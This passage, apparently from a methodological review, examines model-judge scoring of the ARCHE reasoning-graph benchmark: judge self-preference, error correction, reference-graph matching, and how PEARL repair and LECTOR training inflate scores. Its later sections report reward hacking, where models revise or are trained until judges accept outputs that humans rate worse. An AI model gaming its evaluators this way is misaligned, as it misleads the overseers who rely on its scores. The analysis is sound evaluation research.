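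Language models can favour their own answers when judging other tasks, which is a reason to check for the same bias when they label reasoning steps. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much judges raise the scores of their own answers after allowing for the answers' quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The study found no favouritism towards other models from the same developer in the Llama and Mistral judges.

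The size of the bias varies widely between judges. In *UDA* (2025), some judges rated their own answers up to 90 per cent higher than other judges did on one benchmark, while others rated theirs up to 38 per cent lower. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can process images and found some self-preference in all of them. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o, so ARCHE's results could depend on which of its two panels voted. In nine of twelve pairings among judges based on Qwen models, the judge also favoured the related model's output.

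Self-preference may be weaker when judgments depend less on taste. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) had models judge short answers taken from a passage, and found relatively little self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B. But its strictest measure counted self-preference only when a model accepted its own answer and every other judge rejected it, which would miss milder bias. Judging ARCHE steps probably depends on taste more than judging these short answers does, but less than judging open-ended writing. The software replaces many premises with text from the papers, which removes some of a model's own phrasing, but the conclusions and any added premises remain in the model's words.

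*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a design that would suit ARCHE well. Judges never score their own outputs, and the study varies the model families of the judges and the answers to estimate family preference separately from answer quality. Even without new votes, Li and colleagues could compare each judge's verdicts on its own steps with the other two judges' verdicts on the same steps. If o3 accepted 50 per cent of its own steps and the other judges accepted 40 per cent of them, and o3 was no more lenient than they were on other models' steps, that would be good evidence of self-preference.

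### Correcting a score for judge error

If researchers know how often judges make each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true share of good steps. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Let a be the share of good steps that the judges accept, and b the share of bad steps that they reject. Suppose both are 88 per cent. The judges accepted 40.0 per cent of o3's deductions, so the corrected figure is (0.400 − 0.12) ÷ 0.76, or 36.8 per cent. For Grok 3's abductions, the observed 87.1 per cent becomes 98.8 per cent. Equal error rates pull every score towards 50 per cent, so the correction lowers scores below 50 per cent and raises those above it. The gap between these two scores grows from 47 points to 62.

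The two error rates needn't be equal, and an average accuracy of 88 per cent allows very different corrections.

| Judges | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected | o3's deductions (observed 40.0%) | Grok 3's abductions (observed 87.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 88% | 88% | 36.8% | 98.8% |
| Lenient | 96% | 80% | 26.3% | 88.3% |
| Strict | 80% | 96% | 47.4% | 109.3% |

If the judges are lenient, many of the o3 deductions they accept are bad, and o3's corrected score falls by about a third. The impossible figure in the last row means that judges this strict would have accepted fewer than 87.1 per cent of Grok 3's abductions, even if all of them were good.

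ARCHE's validation sample doesn't supply a and b directly. Li and colleagues chose steps by the panel's verdict, so the sample shows how often an accepted step is good, but the formula requires how often a good step is accepted. The two figures are close if the judges accept about half of all steps, and ARCHE's judges accepted 56 per cent on a simple average across models and types. For Grok 3, the two figures differ widely. If 88 per cent of its accepted abductions and 12 per cent of its rejected ones were good, the true share of good abductions would be 78.2 per cent, not 98.8.

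Lee and colleagues explain that the formula is usually safer because it assumes only that judges accept good steps at the same rate whoever wrote them, and likewise for bad steps. The share of accepted steps that are good also depends on how often the model writes good steps, so a share measured on one set of steps may not hold for another.

A judge can also be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' quality as a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. Applying the same correction to both models could make the better one appear clearly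 worse. In ARCHE, the judges' accuracy may vary by type of inference as well as by model, so a single figure of 88 per cent isn't enough to correct all the published scores.

The correction also applies only to steps given to the judges, and software had already rejected about three quarters of GPT-4o's steps for format errors. Putting GPT-4o's REA of 15.8 per cent into the formula therefore gives a figure that is far too low, 5 per cent. Correcting the accuracy on the well-formed steps first, and then counting the format errors as wrong, gives 16 to 17 per cent.

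The margin of error for a corrected score should include uncertainty from the judges as well as from the test. If people had labelled 100 good and 100 bad steps to establish the 88 per cent figures, the uncertainty in those figures alone would add a margin of about 6 points either way to o3's 36.8 per cent.

### Why use a panel at all?

One practical reason to use model judges is to save time and money. The ten models attempted about 8,000 steps in all. If half passed the format check and a person spent two minutes on each, reading them once would take more than 130 hours, and much of the material requires scientific training. Li and colleagues put the cost of their evaluation at roughly $4 per paper for all ten models, or $280 for the whole benchmark.

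Model judges can also apply the same instructions to every step, and small changes to those instructions may not matter much. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random, the panel's accuracy on MNLI stayed between 71.8 and 72.9 per cent, which shows that the panel was consistent but doesn't show that its labels were correct.

A panel also protects against choosing a poor judge. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0 per cent of MNLI items, while its members averaged 67.5 per cent. The best member did at least as well as the panel on the inference datasets, but Kohli could identify it only by using the right answers. Kohli also reports that Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models beat a single large judge on six datasets. These results make it plausible that Li and colleagues' panel beat each of its members, even if their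 sample exaggerated the difference.

People still have to label some steps to calibrate the judges, and it might be better to estimate the score directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrated judges give a more precise estimate than those labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, was accurate enough to do so, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

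Their formula implies that model judges that are right on 88 per cent of both good and bad steps give a more precise estimate than people alone if the true share of good steps is between about 24 and 76 per cent. This assumes an almost unlimited supply of steps to judge. ARCHE has about 800 attempted steps per model, so the real range would be narrower. Model judges could improve the estimate for o3's deductions, where the corrected share is 36.8 per cent. For Grok 3's abductions, at 98.8 per cent, having people label a random sample and using their verdicts directly would be better.

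## Can a graph be scored against a human-written reference?

A reference graph is one that someone draws in advance as the right answer. Comparing a model's graph with it can reveal missing steps, or a chain of sound steps that isn't the author's argument, and ARCHE's scoring detects neither fault. But one argument often has several correct graphs, and people make mistakes when they write references. Both problems look manageable for short deductions and are much harder for inductions and abductions.

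### What ARCHE's scoring misses

In ARCHE, a panel of judges checks each step separately, without a reference for what the whole graph should contain. Suppose a model is given the tadpole paper and returns only the first induction, that tadpole numbers fall in ponds that take in road salt. If the judges accept it, REA is 100 per cent. EC falls to 60 per cent because food and frogs are missing, but that score doesn't show which inferences the model left out. A four-step reference would show which three are missing.

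Suppose the model's argument is that feeding will restore the frogs because it worked in a lake described in a cited abstract, while the paper's argument is that food is scarce in the salted ponds. The judges could accept every step of the wrong argument, but comparing it with a reference would reveal the error.

ARCHE has one small reference, a list of core entities for each paper. Li and colleagues call this list the "gold-standard" set, but it contains only terms and is written by a model, o3.

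### Matching trees in EntailmentBank

The standard way to compare two graphs of this kind comes from EntailmentBank (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*). Three trained students wrote trees for 1,840 school science questions. The trees show how each answer follows from a few source sentences, in an average of 3.2 steps. Each tree took about 20 minutes to write and review.

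The scoring software first pairs the intermediate conclusions in the model's tree with those in the reference. For each one, it collects the source sentences that the conclusion ultimately rests on, and looks for the reference conclusion with the greatest overlap:

overlap = source sentences under both conclusions ÷ source sentences under either

A conclusion with no overlap gets a blank partner. The software then compares three things:

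- **Leaves:** whether the model used the same source sentences as the reference.
- **Steps:** whether each step has exactly the same premises as its partner.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether paired conclusions mean roughly the same, according to a program that rates the similarity of sentences.

Each comparison gives an F1 score, which falls if the model leaves out parts of the reference or adds parts that aren't in it. A tree is fully correct only if all three scores are perfect.

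Scoring a graph against a human-written reference works badly when a conclusion has two good derivations. Suppose the premises are (1) every newt is an amphibian, (2) every amphibian is cold-blooded, and (3) this animal is a newt. There are two natural ways to derive from them that this animal is cold-blooded.

| | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 and 3, so this animal is an amphibian | 1 and 2, so every newt is cold-blooded |
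| Second step | That and 2, so this animal is cold-blooded | That and 3, so this animal is cold-blooded |

Both trees use all three premises, so the model scores 100 per cent on leaves. The intermediate conclusions share one source sentence out of three, so the software pairs them. But neither of the model's steps has the same premises as the step it is paired with, so the model scores zero on steps. The intermediate conclusions also differ in meaning, so they would presumably fail the comparison of meaning too. All four steps are valid, and ARCHE's judges ought to accept them.

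Dalvi and colleagues measured how much this matters by rating 50 trees themselves. They judged 58 per cent fully correct, while the software's figure for the task was 35.6 per cent. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the software was clearly too strict. This was their easiest task, in which the model was given exactly the sentences used in the reference and only had to arrange them. In the hardest task, the model had to find its own sentences in a large collection. Dalvi and colleagues removed sentences from that collection that closely resembled those in the reference, so that the model couldn't easily build a different valid tree.

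Nobody could do that to a scientific paper without changing its argument. ARCHE's source codes would make leaves easier to match, since two graphs that cite (4,2,0) are using the same viewpoint. However, an introduction often repeats a fact that several of its cited abstracts also report, so two graphs could cite different codes for the same premise. Premises that the model adds all have the code (0,0,0), so matching them would depend on their wording.

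### How many valid derivations are there?

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 logic problems, each with between 2 and 19 valid paths to the same conclusion. In one, the task is to prove that a research team completes its study of drought-resistant wheat. In the shortest proof, the team does its fieldwork in either spring or summer, and given its equipment, either season leads to a completed study. In another proof, the team hasn't violated its ethical guidelines, so it follows them, so it doesn't publish preliminary findings. But it would publish them if it didn't complete the study, so it completes the study. The two proofs have no premises in common, so if one were the reference, the other would score zero even on leaves.

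LogicGraph defines a path as a set of premises that proves the conclusion but no longer does if any one of them is removed. The two newt derivations use the same premises, so they count as a single path. A problem can therefore have more different trees than paths.

These counts don't show how often ordinary arguments have several derivations, because the software that generated the problems was designed to add extra paths. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It formalizes simplified criminal laws, invented regulations and a university's expenses policy, then uses an algorithm to list every derivation of each answer, excluding derivations with unnecessary steps. The 1,379 problems have an average of 192 derivations each, with about 5 for problems in which one rule takes priority over another and 788 for those in which one rule modifies another. Many of these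 derivations probably differ only in detail, but an exact match would still treat them as different.

### Checking proofs without a reference

A deductive benchmark can avoid the matching problem by checking the logic directly. In LogicGraph, a language model translates each step of a proof into formal notation, and the theorem prover Prover9 tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Prover9 also tests whether the final conclusion follows from all the premises the proof uses, so any valid path passes, however unusual.

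Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared this check with the verdicts of four graduate students who co-authored the paper. The best version agreed with the students on 98.8 per cent of steps and 95.2 per cent of whole proofs. Language models acting as judges reached at most 87.2 and 83.9 per cent, even though they could consult reference proofs. A typical mistake was accepting a step with a missing rule, apparently because the models filled in the rule themselves.

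The check has an advantage in LogicGraph that it wouldn't have in ARCHE, because the researchers wrote LogicGraph's problems from formulas. Every premise therefore has an exact formula, and the researchers gave the translator examples of how the sentences and formulas correspond. In ARCHE, a sentence about ruthenium compounds has no such formula. This kind of check also can't replace a reference for detecting the two faults described earlier, since a valid proof may still omit most of a paper's reasoning or use steps that the paper didn't.

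### People's derivations in P-FOLIO

*P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a typed reference, because its annotators named a rule of inference for every step. All the rules are deductive, so the labels divide deduction more finely than Peirce's three types do. Six people with training in logic wrote 1,430 proofs for an existing set of problems. At each step, the annotator listed one or two premises and wrote what followed from them. Proofs of up to five steps took about five minutes on average, while longer ones took about an hour.

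In a pilot, different annotators sometimes wrote different proofs of the same conclusion. Annotation was so slow that the final dataset has only one proof per problem. To allow for other routes, Yu and colleagues sampled up to 20 proofs from a model and counted a success if any followed a path similar to the human one. They used GPT-4 to make the comparison. GPT-4's own proofs matched the human proof on 55.3 per cent of problems with one attempt and 66.9 per cent with 20.

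These results suggest that a single reference can work fairly well for simple problems. Yu and colleagues read GPT-4's proofs and found that it reached the right answer by sound reasoning on 58.2 per cent of problems, only about 3 points more than the share that matched a human proof on one attempt. The two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that few sound proofs differed greatly from the human one. In EntailmentBank the gap was 22 points. Yu and colleagues' looser matching probably explains much of the difference, though a judge that checks only whether two paths are similar may also overlook a missing step.

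Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 single finished steps and asked it to name the rule each one used. It was right on 54.7 per cent of steps that used common rules and 40.8 per cent of those that used complex ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised these figures only to 55.1 and 43.6 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test is good because it measures the ability to name an inference separately from the ability to make one.

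In a companion test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a step's conclusion was true given its premises. The correct answer was always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 85.3 per cent on common rules and 70.7 per cent on complex ones, but because of this flaw the scores are weak evidence that it could follow many inferences it couldn't name.

Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes in naming rules may also have been mistakes in the reference. In Yu and colleagues' example proof, one step goes from "All skyscrapers are in urban areas" to the conclusion that something outside an urban area isn't a skyscraper. The annotator called this modus tollens, which needs "not B" as a second premise to get from "if A then B" to "not A". P-FOLIO's own list includes a better name, transposition, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

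### Auditing the references

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) systematically checked P-FOLIO's proofs. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to translate each human-written step into formal logic and not to correct it. They then used the program Z3 to test whether the step followed from the premises its annotator had cited. If it didn't, they tested it again with all the problem's original premises.

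Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3 per cent) passed every check. The derivations contained 1,514 steps, and Z3 could test 1,305 of them. The rest had no usable translation or had a structural fault, most often a reference to an earlier step that didn't exist.

| Result for each tested step | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full set of premises | 191 |
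| Didn't follow: human reasoning error | 21 |
| Didn't follow: error in o3-mini's translation | 11 |
| Didn't follow: error in the dataset's formal version of the problem | 7 |

So the annotators seldom reasoned badly. They made errors in 21 of the tested steps, or 1.6 per cent. In one case, the premise was that three things aren't all true of a Harry Styles song: that it is classical music, that Max listens to it and that it is from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song isn't from the 12th century. This is true, but it doesn't follow from the premise, which only means that at least one of the three is false.

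Incomplete or mistaken citations were far more common. One annotator concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, but cited only the premise about a man's memberships and not the one giving his nationality and occupation. The proof that Yu and colleagues print, about a house that is either creepy or terrifying, has a similar fault. The annotator first shows that creepy houses aren't skyscrapers, then that terrifying buildings aren't either. The next two steps depend on these results in that order, but the annotator cites them in reverse, so neither step follows from what it cites, although the conclusion is correct.

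Slips like these hardly affect a reader, but they matter a lot for matching because EntailmentBank's software accepts a step only if its premises are exactly those in the reference. A model would therefore lose the point for correctly citing both premises about the German politician and gain it by copying the annotator's omission.

Ansari and Liza also checked 50 randomly chosen translations of steps that had passed and found 46 faithful. They didn't report a similar check of the 191 steps that followed only from the full set of premises. Some of those steps may also be mistranslated, because a translation that is stronger than the original sentence might need premises that the annotator had no reason to cite.

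The sample was also cleaner than P-FOLIO as a whole, because Ansari and Liza excluded 354 problems whose published formal versions didn't support their answers. They didn't test whether the annotators had named the right rules, so the audit gives no error rate for the labels.

### When the steps aren't deductions

Z3 and Prover9 can't certify a good induction or abduction, because they test only for deductive validity.

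Logic can still test part of an abduction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* uses artificial problems in which a program can check whether a model's hypotheses, together with the known facts, imply every observation. Hypotheses that pass would account for the observations, but many different sets can pass, including needlessly complicated ones.

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. Reversing the digits, dividing the number by itself and always answering 1 all fit, but for 25 the first rule gives 52 and the others give 1. If the reference contains only one of these rules, a model that proposes another may be marked wrong even though both fit the evidence.

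He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models on four sets of puzzles, and report that scoring against a single answer rejects about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses. That figure is probably too high for puzzles in their usual form, because the models saw only one to four observations, which a great many rules could fit. Two hypotheses that fit the observations also aren't necessarily equally plausible, since a rule that merely listed the observations would fit them too.

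He et al. propose scoring without a reference. A model generates several hypotheses, and software measures whether they fit the observations, how many new cases they make predictions for, and how much those predictions differ. This suits number puzzles, where a hypothesis can be run as a program. A hypothesis such as "Food is scarce in ponds that take in road salt" doesn't give definite predictions that software could compare.

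ARCHE is easier to score fairly against a reference because its task is to extract an argument that already exists. If a paper attributes the missing tadpoles to scarce food, a graph that attributes them to salt poisoning misreports the paper and can fairly be marked wrong, even though poisoning may be the better explanation. A benchmark that asked models for their own explanation of the missing tadpoles should accept either answer.

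Even with extraction, more than one graph can be correct. Two careful readers could divide the paper's argument into different steps or supply different unstated premises. They could also assign different types to the same step, as with the inference about grey elephants.

### Accepting more than one graph

The most direct remedy is to keep a set of accepted graphs and score the model's graph against the closest one. *HOLogicBench* does this with its complete lists of derivations. The match must be to one whole reference, so a model can't get credit for combining pieces of incompatible arguments. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) describes a suitable way to store such sets, in which premises that jointly support a conclusion form one record and each alternative derivation gets its own. An RLT can't store alternative derivations because it allows only one set of premises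 per conclusion.

No algorithm can list every acceptable graph for a scientific paper, so several experts would have to draw their own, which is feasible. At EntailmentBank's pace of about six minutes a step, three experts could each draw a 12-step graph for every one of the 70 ARCHE papers in a total of roughly 260 hours, plus time to read the papers. EntailmentBank took about 600 hours.

A large set of references doesn't remove every difficulty. Wu, Xu and colleagues used a model to compare five models' reasoning with up to three of the most similar derivations for each problem. The models answered 55 to 69 per cent of the problems correctly, but their F1 scores for matching a derivation were only 23 to 28 per cent. Wu, Xu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the answers are poorly justified, but part of it may come from a difference in detail. Derivations in the benchmark average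 33 steps, while the models' answers are short, and a model that compresses five steps into one sentence will match few of them.

Partial credit makes such results easier to interpret. *HOLogicBench* separately reports the share of the model's steps that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's steps that appear in the model's answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest on the first measure (35.9 per cent) and lowest on the second (19.9 per cent), which suggests that it left out many steps. A combined score would hide this, and an overall comparison of wording is even less informative, since all five models scored between 75.5 and 76.1 per cent on it.

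For explanations, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* gives partial credit for simplicity. If a model's hypotheses account for all the observations, its score is

quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the reference

where a "use" is one appearance in the proof of an observation. In one example, the reference has three hypotheses with three uses each, an average of 3. A model proposes five hypotheses with ten uses in all, an average of 2. It scores 0.67, while an all-or-nothing comparison would give it zero. The formula rewards a few broad hypotheses over many narrow ones, which is sensible in an artificial world built that way but may not always favour the true explanation in science.

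Partial credit can't show whether a model considered the right alternatives. Salimi and colleagues point out in AbductionBench that a model may answer wrongly because it never generated the correct hypothesis or because it considered and rejected it. They recommend reporting, alongside the final score, how a model uses evidence and handles rival hypotheses. To support this, a reference graph would need to include the rejected explanations, but ARCHE's format has no way to record them.

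A third possibility is to require only the steps that annotators agree on. Suppose five experts each draw a graph of the tadpole paper. All five include the generalisation about road salt and the guess about food, but only two include a step about restoring frogs. The benchmark could require the first two steps and make the third optional. A model would lose credit for omitting a required step, and judges would assess any extra steps on their merits. To avoid the newt problem, a required step could count as matched if the model reached its conclusion from the same source statements, combined in any order.

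Checking whether a graph includes the steps that experts agree on would probably be the fairest use of references for ARCHE, because it would penalise clear omissions without requiring the graph to match one expert's. But experts are most likely to agree on the steps a paper states outright. The steps they would disagree about are often those with unstated premises, and recovering those premises is the main purpose of extracting a latent reasoning chain.

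## What happens when graphs are repaired, or models trained, to raise the score?

Typed-graph scores rise a lot when researchers repair graphs or train models to raise them. In the PEARL project, Su and colleagues used judges' verdicts to repair graphs that five newer models had drawn for the ARCHE papers, and average REA rose from 33.9 to 90.6 per cent. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, LECTOR, with a graph score as part of its reward, and that score rose from 47.8 to 74.5 out of 100. Some of this is probably real improvement. But both projects used the same kind of verdict to guide the changes and to measure the result, and neither team ran the comparisons that would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

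### How PEARL repairs a graph

PEARL, published in July 2026, involves no training. It takes a model's raw answer and works through six steps:

1. **Recover the graph.** The software looks for anything graph-like in the answer. It tries a strict DOT reader first, then a tolerant one that accepts loose punctuation and stray prose. It doesn't invent missing nodes or arrows.
2. **Normalise it.** The software restores the standard label names, deletes duplicates and broken arrows, and makes the graph end in a single root.
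3. **Collect verdicts.** Judges vote on each step. The software calculates REA and a score called content grounding (CG), which seems to be ARCHE's Entity Coverage under another name.
4. **Repair rejected steps.** Accepted steps stay as the backbone of the graph. The software changes the labels or the content of the rejected ones.
5. **Rebuild the final claim.** The software writes a root that states the paper's main claim or proposal.
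6. **Judge again.** Judges vote afresh on everything that changed, while accepted steps that stayed the same keep their old votes. If a step still fails, the software can make a limited number of further attempts or prune it.

A graph passes the final "strict gate" only if CG and REA are both 100 per cent.

The tadpole graph could be repaired well or badly. Its REA was 50 per cent, because the judges rejected the guess that food is scarce and the last step had a wrong label. Correcting the label alone raises REA to 75 per cent. To get the guess accepted, the software might find a cited abstract reporting that algae had thinned out in salted ponds, which would be a real improvement. It might instead add the rule that tadpole numbers fall only where food is scarce, which would make the step a valid deduction from a dubious premise.

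It might also prune the guess and keep "food is scarce" as a bare premise. The induction about road salt would then support nothing, so it would have to be removed too. The two remaining deductions are both valid, so REA would be 100 per cent for a graph that had lost all its evidence. The coverage requirement gives some protection, since this graph no longer mentions roadside ponds, but rewording one node would restore the mention.

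### Five newer models, before and after

The "before" scores come from graphs that had already been through extraction and a round of structural repair.

| Model | REA before | REA after | CG before | CG after | Graphs passing the gate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 88.6% | 78.5% | 88.3% | 61 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.1% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 80.6% | 53 of 70 |
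| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 68 of 70 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 27.7% | 90.1% | 82.3% | 88.9% | 59 of 70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 31.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 59 of 70 |
| All five | 33.9% | 90.6% | 82.7% | 89.6% | 300 of 350 |

Newer models have since replaced these five, but nobody seems to have published ARCHE scores for the replacements. Coverage has improved much more than accuracy since the 2025 results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.8 per cent on REA and 53.1 on coverage, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.9 and 78.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's REA is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. However, Su and colleagues don't name their judges, so stricter judging could have lowered the newer scores and obscured some progress.

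None of the 350 graphs passed the gate before repair, but this is weak evidence that the graphs were poor, because judges have to accept every step. A 12-step graph whose steps each had a 90 per cent chance of acceptance would pass only 28 per cent of the time. For the same reason, the 300 passes after repair are more than ordinary good drafting would produce. We would expect that many from a procedure that keeps revising a graph until the judges have no objections.

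The averages after repair fit this description closely. Claude's 88.6 per cent is what 62 perfect graphs and 8 zeros would give, and Gemini's 82.9 per cent is what 58 perfect graphs and 12 zeros would give. Across all five models the total is 317 perfect graphs, which is also the number of final graphs that Su and colleagues could put through a separate check of sources. So an REA of 90.6 per cent probably means that about nine papers in ten ended up with a graph whose every step the judges accepted and the rest with no usable graph, not that a typical graph has a few bad steps.

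Su and colleagues sort the 50 failures by cause. In 31 cases, the original graph had no part reliable enough to build on. Thirteen graphs reached the final evaluation but missed the required scores, four got worse on a score during repair, and two failed a final judgment. The 13 and the 4 add up to 17, the difference between 317 and 300, so these graphs presumably had perfect steps but missed some of the paper's key terms.

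### What did the repairs improve?

Su and colleagues also tested partial versions of PEARL.

| Version | Graphs passing the gate |
|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 of 350 |
| New root only, without repeated feedback | 102 |
| Original root kept, rejected steps not repaired | 125 |
| No new root built | 130 |
| Full PEARL | 300 |

Su and colleagues conclude that a better final claim doesn't fix a graph whose supporting steps still fail, and their figures support this. The 125 passes are more revealing. That version repaired no rejected steps, yet over a third of the graphs went from failing to perfect, presumably because the software dropped the steps that the judges had rejected. The paper doesn't report the number of steps before and after repair, which would show how many were dropped.

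The other 175 passes needed the full procedure, which also gives a step more chances to be accepted. Suppose that judges wrongly accept 12 per cent of bad steps, and that the software rewords one bad step several times without improving it. If the votes were independent, the step would have a 32 per cent chance of acceptance within three attempts and 47 per cent within five. Votes from the same judges on similar wording aren't independent, so the real figures would be lower. Either way, the procedure favours acceptance, because it never rechecks a bad step that the judges accept at first. Good steps that the judges wrongly rejected also get another chance, and the gain from accepting those is legitimate.

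Scores can drift away from quality in this way even when no model is being trained. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had a language model revise essays repeatedly in response to a model evaluator. The evaluator's scores went up while human scores went down.

Repairing arguments until they pass a logical test can also change what they claim. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined AAR, an earlier system that rewrites an argument until a program confirms that it is valid and a model judge accepts it as faithful to the original. Every argument came out valid, but by GPT-5.2's assessment, AAR had unfaithfully turned 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments into deductive ones. Some of its premises were also too general, as when "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "all medicines reduce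 cold symptoms". Ryu and colleagues got better results by having the judge check separately for inaccurate, missing and unnecessary premises. PEARL's gate includes no such test of faithfulness.

Su and colleagues did test, outside the gate, whether the sentences each node cites support it. They used MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking tool.

| Graphs | Nodes supported | Nodes with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
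| As first extracted (345 graphs) | 51.1% | 26.7% |
| Before PEARL's repair (350) | 58.4% | 14.1% |
| After PEARL's repair (317) | 55.7% | 18.4% |

REA nearly tripled while support for the nodes fell slightly. Su and colleagues reply that the stages have different sets of nodes, so the figures can't be compared on a single scale, and that they meant the check to help auditors, not to be a condition for passing. They also point out that PEARL logs its edits and has every altered step judged again.

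The figures before and after repair cover different nodes. If both columns are shares of all nodes, then 68 per cent of the nodes with some evidence to check had support both before and after repair. The small fall in overall support would then come entirely from the larger share of nodes without evidence, which would follow if repairs added unstated rules. PEARL therefore probably didn't damage the link to the papers, but it didn't improve it either. The logs are a strength because anyone can use them to count the pruned steps and read the added premises. Fresh votes are a weaker safeguard if they come from the judges whose objections guided the repair.

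### Training a model on the graph score

ARCHE ends by suggesting that developers reward models for reasoning in accordance with formal types. LECTOR, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does roughly this. The projects also share researchers. Pengze Li, ARCHE's first author, also worked on PEARL and LECTOR, Xi Chen worked on ARCHE and PEARL, and Wanli Ouyang and Shixiang Tang worked on ARCHE and LECTOR. Such overlap is normal in a line of research, but it means that outsiders have done little testing of the score.

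LECTOR's task differs from ARCHE's. The model reads a paper's methods, results and analyses, but not its introduction, and draws a typed graph of the argument. It then writes an introduction using only the graph and the paper's reference list. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward had five parts.

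| Part of the reward | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Graph validity | A judge accepts more of the arrows, and the graph includes more key concepts from the real introduction |
| Faithfulness | The new introduction keeps to the content of the graph |
| Paper consistency | It resembles the real introduction in wording, meaning and key points |
| Academic quality | A judge finds it coherent, complete and scholarly, and at least as good as the real one |
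| References | It cites the right works in suitable places |

The dataset has 10,200 papers from *Nature Communications*, mostly in physics and related fields, with 10,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. On the test papers, graph quality (the average of REA and EC) rose by 26.7 points, an increase of 56 per cent over the starting score. Xiao and colleagues write the rise as "+26.7%", and their figure of 3.3 per cent for paper consistency is also in points.

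Several variants show how much the graph contributed to the writing. All scores below are out of 100.

| Training | Graph quality | Writing quality | Paper consistency | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Full LECTOR | 74.5 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Introduction written directly, with no graph | – | 82.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| No reward for graph quality | 40.8 | 81.5 | 46.6 | 51.3 |
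| No reward for writing quality | 89.0 | 25.8 | 45.3 | 58.8 |
| Graph extraction only | 94.3 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 50.0 |

A model trained to write introductions directly did almost as well as LECTOR, except on citations. Without the graph reward, the model produced worse graphs after training than before, yet its writing score fell by only 1.9 points. High graph scores evidently aren't necessary for good introductions.

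Better graphs seem to help a weak writer. When the untrained model wrote from LECTOR's graphs instead of its own, its writing score rose from 54.6 to 64.0. Training the model only to extract graphs also raised the score, to 66.2. These results are the best evidence in the study that the graphs contain something useful, since neither writer had been trained to write introductions.

None of the variants isolates the effect of the typed labels. Xiao and colleagues never trained a model on the same graphs with unlabelled arrows, so any benefit might come from laying out premises and conclusions rather than from the labels. The reward may not depend on the types either. As they describe it, the judge checks each arrow separately for whether the premise supports the conclusion, while ARCHE's judges evaluate all the premises of a step together.

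LECTOR's version of "abduction-knowledge", which already contains the explanation, may also make abductions easier to pass. If a premise states that scarce food explains the missing tadpoles, concluding that food is scarce takes little further inference. These differences make the two projects' graph scores hard to compare. In ARCHE, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both average about 48 across REA and EC. On LECTOR's test, o3 scored 69.0 and Gemini 35.7.

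The graph-only result, 94.3, is well above o3's score and comes from a presumably much smaller model. That model may have become very good at extracting arguments, or it may have learned which steps the judge tends to accept. Qwen3-235B was the judge for both the training reward and the final assessment, so either could explain the score.

Xiao and colleagues had eight experts rate introductions to 20 of the test papers on a scale of 1 to 5. LECTOR averaged 3.73, o3 3.71, the real introductions 3.52 and the untrained model 2.38. Human and model ratings correlated strongly, at 0.815. This is good evidence that the writing improved. But the experts didn't rate the graphs or see introductions from the model trained without a graph, so their ratings don't show that typed reasoning was responsible.

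### Telling better reasoning from better compliance

The simplest improvement would be to score the results with judges that had no part in the training or repair. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for models trained to answer medical and science questions. One judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and set the reward. Three others, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers without affecting training.

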